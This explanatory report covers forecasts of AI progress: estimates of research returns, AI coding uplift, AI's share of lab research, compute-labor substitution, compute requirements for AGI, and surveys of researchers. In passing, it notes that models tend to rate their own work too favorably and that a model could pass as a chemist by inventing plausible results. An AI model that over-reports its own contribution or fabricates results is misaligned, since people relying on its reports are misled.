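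Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Suppose AI has taken over all of the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency improves 32-fold in about 300 days. If *r* is 3, the same improvement takes about 73 days.

### Estimates of *r*

Analysts estimate *r* by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates that Tadepalli and Forethought collect.

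| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for optimising plans | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms improve. Assuming the same growth in staff, *r* would be about 0.55 using the slowest estimate for training, 1.6-fold a year, and about 2.1 using the sixfold estimate from benchmark scores. These conversions are rough because the efficiency and staffing figures cover different years.

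Forethought guesses that *r* is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most estimates in the table because it includes improvements that efficiency figures leave out, such as better software around the model and new abilities. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose hardware stops growing, since researchers made all the past gains while their compute was expanding.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

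AI already supplies part of the research effort, and programming is where people have tried hardest to measure how much. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The measurements disagree widely:

| Evidence from 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's study, February | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, covering all AI research labor | 1.7 |
| Estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo | 2 |
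| Anthropic's survey of its staff | 4 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2021 to 2025 | 8 |

The first four come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project. The last comes from Anthropic, via VibeCodeHQ.

METR's result is probably too low. METR believes people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, because they would have had to give it up for some of their work. The study therefore included too many of the people AI helped least.

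Anthropic's survey probably errs in the other direction, overstating how much AI helps. According to TokenFeed, the median guess among 130 employees polled in March was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, but Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Employees had to guess what they would have produced without AI, and they work for a company that sells it. However, they were also using Anthropic's most capable model, so some of the gap with METR's study may be real.

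The amount of code is an even weaker measure. An engineer who can produce code with little effort will write tools that weren't worth writing before, and AI may use 300 lines where a person would use 100. Anthropic also considers the eightfold figure an overstatement.

The surveys may measure changes in uplift more reliably than its level. As Lifland and colleagues point out, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 seven months later. Unless they were exaggerating much more by the second survey, AI had become much more useful to them.

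Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes that part four times as fast, the whole job takes

0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625

of the time it used to, a speed-up of 1.6. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, unless AI helped with the other half as well.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

There is just as much disagreement about how much overall AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold increase in researcher productivity, about ten times the increase it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of fivefold, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eightfold.

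METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 counts against the 40-fold figure. METR estimates that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and it's hard to believe that uplift rose tenfold in the few months since the survey.

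The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report put the speed-up at just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low,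 but thinks those models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish such figures regularly.

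IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's involvement from none to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, which is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

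Anthropic weighted the categories by the time its staff spend on them, so 26% is a share of current staff time, not of scientific importance. If that quarter of the work took people no time, they could do the rest 1.35 times as fast. The figure also depends on Claude's judgment of its own role, and models tend to rate their own work too favorably. That bias was probably present in February too, so the rise since then is more convincing than the 26% figure itself.

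OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people did. A day of agent work isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's work, though, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

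Both companies' figures show AI doing more of the execution while people still make the decisions. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. At Anthropic, Claude can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". Claude is also getting better at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. In Anthropic's tests, it matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

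### Faster progress on fixed hardware

Forethought argues that once AI can do all of the research, progress could speed up sharply even without new chips. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years probably millions. If each copy matched a leading researcher, the company's research effort would immediately increase by orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that efficiency would then double every one or two months, rather than about every six. Whether the doubling time kept falling would depend on *r*.

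The first AI system able to do all of AI research might need a huge amount of computation. If a copy had to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But that would delay the effect on AI progress more than prevent it, since the cost of running a system with a given capability falls quickly.

Efficiency has to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli adds that the share of research work only people can do also has to shrink fast enough. AI might remain unable to do some research tasks, and if those tasks are essential, the people doing them become the bottleneck however efficient the rest becomes. Tadepalli estimates the human-only share from METR's time horizons. If long research tasks are as common as METR's task suite implies, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only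 work.

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. Progress took off in none of the simulations where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. It may also be too high, because METR's tasks are tidier than most research and the model assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments never slows research.

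### Whether experiments need more compute

The main objection to Forethought's argument is the shortage of chips for experiments. A million AI researchers could come up with many ideas, but they would have to test them, and on fixed hardware they would all compete for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe research effort *F* as a mixture of research compute *K* and labor *L*, which includes AI labor:

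*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

Here *γ* is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labor but no more compute:

| *σ* | Increase in research effort | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
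| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

If *σ* is below 1, effort soon reaches a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One paper estimated *σ*, which measures how easily labor and compute replace each other, from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means labor and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

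Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier-sized experiments it could run. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying it. This gave a *σ* of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra labor would achieve nothing without more experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The second estimate is also weak because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, and so in effect that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

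A compromise is to set *σ* at 1, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does for research in general, and give labor a weight of 0.7, which is about its share of research spending. Then 100 times as much labor produces 25 times as much research effort. But AI companies spend a larger share on compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.9 billion on everything except computing. Even if all of the $2.9 billion had paid for researchers, labor's weight would be only 0.41, and 100 times as much labor would produce less than seven times as much effort. Progress on fixed hardware would then accelerate only if *r*, measured against labor and compute together, was above 2.4.

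These calculations treat the compute needed for an experiment as fixed, and Forethought's best reply is that better algorithms would reduce it. If an experiment the size of GPT-3 needed a thousandth of the compute, researchers could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. This works only if experiments of that size remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at a tenth of the size of the largest model, and the company uses every gain in efficiency to make that model more capable, they can never run more than ten experiments at once on the same amount of compute.

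Evidence is mixed on how small experiments can be and still be useful. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop failures early. But some ideas that helped Karpathy's five-minute models didn't help larger ones, and the most valuable known improvements, such as transformers, show most of their benefit only at large scale. A company with fixed hardware would never reach a new scale where it could discover the next such improvement.

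OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that its researchers already have more ideas than they have compute to test. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of that compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

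If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, extra AI labor has sped up research so far despite limits on compute. But the doubling METR found doesn't settle whether labor can replace compute, because effort can double even when *σ* is 0.5. A speed-up of five or ten times would be much better evidence that it can. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too limited to forecast how automated research will develop, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

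Training time is another obstacle, because a better algorithm may not improve the AI researchers until the company trains a new model with it. Forethought replies that companies can use part of each gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have ten times as much effective compute. Faster progress also makes shorter runs worthwhile. Ignoring growth in spending, the best length in years is 1 / ln(*g*), where *g* is the yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms together. This is 8.6 months if *g* is about 4, as Epoch AI assumes, but only about 53 days if *g* is 1,000. Even 53 days is much longer than a doubling time of one week. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model in 2026, very fast accelerations became less likely.

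## How much computing power AGI would need

Every predicted date for AGI depends on *R*, the amount of compute AGI would need. Premise 4 assumes that *R* is finite and within reach. Forecasters have inferred *R* from the human brain or from how language models improve with scale. The best-known set of estimates ranges from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### Moravec and the speed of the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain by extrapolating from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain. He got about 10¹³ operations a second. He based his forecast on a graph of computing power, on which supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010.

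The hardware arrived on time or early, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. Yudkowsky dates the hardware's arrival to 2008, and Japan's Earth Simulator was already performing about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2002.

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the computation needed to produce one. A computer as fast as a brain that learned as efficiently would need decades to learn what an adult knows. At 10¹³ operations a second, 32 years of experience (about a billion seconds) comes to 10²² operations, which would have taken the Earth Simulator nearly nine years. The omission is easier to see now than in 1988, when programmers wrote most AI systems by hand and a chess program could play without long training.

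In 1999, Moravec moved his forecast to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Around the same time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also reasoned from the brain's speed and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's estimate.

### Cotra's biological anchors

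In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI using the methods of the time. Transformative AI means AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors.

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ over 32 years. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, at 10²⁸. One reason is that the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that a low figure would have implied that DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had quite likely already used enough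 compute to be transformative.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ floating-point operations.

The other four anchors assume a model that computes about as much as a brain in each "subjective second". This is the time in which the model takes in as much material as a person does in one second, or three to four words when reading. The training compute is then

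FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples depends on the model's size. For three of these anchors, Cotra gave the model as many parameters as neural networks of that speed usually have. For the genome anchor, she gave it as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The middle factor, the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. A model that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 10¹³ examples would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if each example lasted one second, and 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasted a million seconds, or about twelve days. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

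| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are much too low | | 10% |

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

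GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Comparing that with Cotra's figures means multiplying it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over the six years since 2020. At 1.6-fold a year, the slowest estimate for training, the run was equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. At threefold it was equivalent to 7 × 10²⁹, and at sixfold 4 × 10³¹. All three figures exceed the median for the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six, but none reaches the median for any other anchor. Since AI has not yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, the lifetime anchor's median looks too low.

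### Epoch's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a method that avoids most of the biology. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* bases this "direct approach" on the principle that indistinguishability implies competence. If nobody can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be at least as good as they are. The method then works out how much compute a model needs to pass as an expert:

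1. Start from a scaling law, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, and *E* the part of the loss *L* that no model can remove.
2. Treat the difference *L* − *E* as the evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a model or a person wrote the text. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about ln(100)/(*L* − *E*) tokens. If the difference is 0.01, that is 460 tokens.
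3. Allow for the fact that people are worse judges. Epoch's central guess is that they need 53 times as many tokens, which makes about 24,000.
4. Choose how long the model has to go undetected, and find the training compute that makes the difference small enough.

For the last step, Epoch AI started from the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. It reasoned that an AI able to produce research papers as good as real ones would probably be transformative.

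The answer is extremely sensitive to the guesses in steps 3 and 4. With Epoch's central values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, and the best balance of model size and text, the difference shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.154), where *C* is training compute. Passing for ten times as long therefore takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch polled its own staff about the length and got an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The top of that range requires about 20 trillion times as much compute as the bottom. The staff's uncertainty about human judges widens the compute range by another factor of billions. The direct approach relies on guesses about readers instead of a guess about brains, but it leaves *R* about as uncertain as before.

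Epoch presents the result as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a method that needs less computing power than imitating human writing. The framework's author thought that fewer than 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2022 algorithms. This estimate allows for the scaling law being based on ordinary web text, which may be easier to imitate than scientific writing.

Epoch's forecasting model turns each bound into a central estimate by moving it two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. A bound of 10³² becomes an estimate of 10³⁰. With this adjustment, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, but Epoch warned readers not to take the output as its considered view. The framework's author had a median of 2045 after allowing for regulation and other delays.

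If a model's papers can't be distinguished from human-written ones, that is also better evidence of competence for some kinds of paper than for others. Readers can check a proof line by line, but they can't tell from the text of an experimental paper whether the measurements ever happened, so a model could pass as a chemist by inventing plausible results.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that estimates based on the brain are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another.

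On this view, *R* falls as people learn more about building minds. Yudkowsky imagines researchers in 1960 with an unlimited computer. They knew so little that their quickest route to AGI might have been to imitate evolution, which would require perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Today's researchers have gradient descent, which improves a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky suggests that this lowered *R* by about ten orders of magnitude. The next such discovery will lower it again, but we can't predict from biology when that will happen.

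Cotra did assume that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two or three years, but Yudkowsky thought this was implausibly slow and too smooth. At that rate, matching GPT-2 with methods from before the transformer would have taken only about twice the compute. Later experiments support him. Equations that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers imply that an LSTM would need about 380 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the amount used in a recent run that matched GPT-2. That figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, but it would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the smooth trend to hold.

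A related criticism appeared only in 2026. Cotra assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In a comment that appears in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had based this partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning, so they would have given a very similar answer for the AI of 2000 or 2040, but she needed an estimate specific to 2020.

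### What a loose bound is worth

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says the report argues that by the time people can afford one very expensive route to AGI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one, and that it never assumed AGI would come from the methods of 2020. On this argument, new discoveries would make AGI arrive earlier than forecast. This is also his main argument to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

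Karnofsky also defends Moravec. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was far off and not worth thinking about. If it arrives within a few decades of 2010, Moravec's forecast was much closer than theirs. An estimate can be badly wrong about the year and still be better than none. By the same standard, Karnofsky doesn't think the report should change the minds of people who expect AGI sooner for unrelated reasons.

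The bound holds only if the compute-intensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that the GPT design scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Lin, in a review of Cotra's report, raises a similar problem for the evolution anchor, which is that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that includes one capable of AGI and that a computer could search efficiently. Cotra's total for that anchor also covers the animals' nervous systems but not their surroundings, which could take far more computing power to simulate.

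Karnofsky's argument justifies assigning some probability to AGI within a few decades. It gives much weaker support for a median of 2050, because the median depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

### Where the anchors went wrong

By 2026, a median of 2050 looked late to many forecasters. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's main mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and a successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch's measurements. Both models were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the fact that training runs were getting longer. They also assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI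 moved to 2030.

Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithms. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate for transformative AI because, unlike image recognition, it is not a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can improve on directly.

A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ was eleven orders of magnitude away:

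| Assumed growth | Effective compute | Years to reach the anchor | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5× a year | 28 | 2048 |
| Same, with algorithms at 1.7× | 3.2× | 22 | 2042 |
| Epoch's measured compute, with algorithms at 1.6× | 5.8× | 14 | 2034 |
| Epoch's measured compute, with algorithms at 3× | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

The third row complicates Alexander's diagnosis. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, as experiments with public recipes and data suggest, Cotra's error about algorithms was modest, and most of the difference comes from training compute growing faster than she assumed.

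A corrected date of about 2030 also doesn't show that the anchor was right. Alexander points out that the date agrees with current opinion, but current opinion isn't a measurement of *R*. If the true requirement were a million times higher, the date would be only about six years later, and everything observed so far would look the same.

Alexander treats METR's results as some evidence about the horizon. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they aren't transformative, so he rules out a horizon of seconds. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people regularly join and leave long projects. But METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience each training example needs, and the two can differ greatly. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost at once, and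 some of them now complete half of the software tasks that take a person about twelve hours. This suggests training with short horizons can teach fairly long tasks, which would make *R* lower than the longer anchors imply.

Before these results came in, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had also pointed out that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it treated key quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

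### Whether an idea is missing

All these estimates assume that some amount of compute would be enough. Many researchers think current methods lack something that compute can't supply. If they are right, *R* is infinite for those methods until somebody comes up with the missing idea.

The most commonly cited evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Their answers concern one route to AGI, so they don't imply that AGI is far away. The result also depends on what counts as a current approach. A respondent who thought that language models would need to learn from trial and error might have answered "unlikely", but companies have since added that kind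 of learning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has given several reasons for doubting that language models can reach AGI. One is that they write one token at a time and their errors accumulate. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

which falls towards zero as answers get longer.

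METR's time horizons allow a rough test of the formula if each minute of human work counts as one step. GPT-4 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 3.5 minutes, which implies an error rate, *e*, of 18% per minute. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about twelve hours, which implies a rate of about 0.1%. The formula may still be right, but *e* fell by a factor of nearly 200 in three years. Reasoning models can also notice a mistake and go back, while the formula assumes they can't.

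LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within about two years, OpenAI's models could correctly answer a question about this example. LeCun may still be right about robots, since describing what happens to the object is much easier than catching it when it falls.

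François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would be of little help. He argued that simply making language models larger wouldn't solve them, and for five years he was right. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%, at great expense. Chollet called this a breakthrough but said that it wasn't AGI. But GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10%. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set of puzzles in 2025, on which the average person scored 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on that set in February 2026.

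So the sceptics have often been wrong about what models would be unable to do, but they have a better case that making models larger wouldn't be enough. Larger models didn't solve Chollet's puzzles until developers added reinforcement learning and let the models compute for longer before answering. Alexander doesn't consider this change big enough to be the kind of paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected. Someone who does can argue that an idea was missing in 2023 and that researchers found it within about a year.

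The weaknesses that remain fit the sceptics' account fairly well. Models still need far more examples than people do, have trouble learning on the job, and did poorly in 2026 when METR and Epoch gave them work that called for judgment. More compute may fix these problems, as it has fixed others, or fixing them may take another idea.

Even if an idea is missing, the delay could be short. Deep learning became practical in 2012, the transformer arrived in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, so advances of roughly this size have arrived about every six years. If such advances arrive at random at that average rate and AGI needs one more, there is an even chance of finding it within about four years. If AGI needs three more, the median wait is 16 years. Three events are very few for estimating a rate, and nobody knows how many ideas are missing. But the brain shows that the necessary ideas exist,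 and far more people are looking for them now than in 2012.

### Multiplying the steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in 2023 that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely. They listed ten things that all had to happen, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
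| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution about AI's dangers doesn't delay it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
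| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

As the list shows, AGI would need more than training compute to change the economy. But the list also sets a very high bar. For example, it includes robots, which AGI doesn't need under LEAP's definition.

Yudkowsky had earlier named this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. People who use this method tend to underestimate the later probabilities because they don't fully imagine how different the world would be if the earlier steps had succeeded. If there were algorithms for AGI that learns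 faster than people, companies would have an enormous incentive to build chips and power plants, and AI could help design the robots. The method also leaves out other routes to the same result.

Small changes in the individual estimates greatly change the combined probability. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. If each step had an 80% chance instead, the combined probability would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%.

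The lowest number in the list, the 16% chance of running AGI for under $25 an hour, depends on how much computation AGI needs while it runs. At Epoch's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $25 an hour bought about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, nearly three times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. If AGI needs no more computation than that estimate, it would have met the price limit in 2023. If it needs a thousand times as much, and price-performance improves by 35% a year with no help from better algorithms, it wouldn't meet the limit until about 2043.

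## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

People who follow much the same evidence publish dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to the next century. Part of the spread exists because they are forecasting different events. The rest comes from disagreement over whether current trends will last and what might interrupt them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has been polling AI researchers since 2016. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to its October 2023 survey into a forecast with a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do so at every occupation by 2116. The gap between the two dates was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

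The order of the questions may explain some of the gap between the two forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The question about tasks had no such step before it. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate are likely to give a later date.

AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Half the respondents chose a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half chose a probability for each of three years. The wording affected the forecasts, though in principle it shouldn't have. For machines that outperform people at every task, the answers from respondents who chose years implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers from those who chose probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date, 24 years after the survey, combines the two.

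To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years instead would not have been sensible, because some people gave enormous numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculates that the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

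Averaging probabilities gives extra influence to people who disagree with the majority. Suppose five researchers put the chance of automation by some year at 2%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. Answers about all occupations were skewed this way for 2040 and 2060. Adamczewski used medians, merged the questions about tasks and occupations, and got a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

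Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, so there is no more reason to treat 2073 as the researchers' view than 2047. The researchers disagree too much for any single date to represent them. A quarter gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

The dates also move in jumps. The forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which first-time respondents also gave 2060, but researchers who had answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076.

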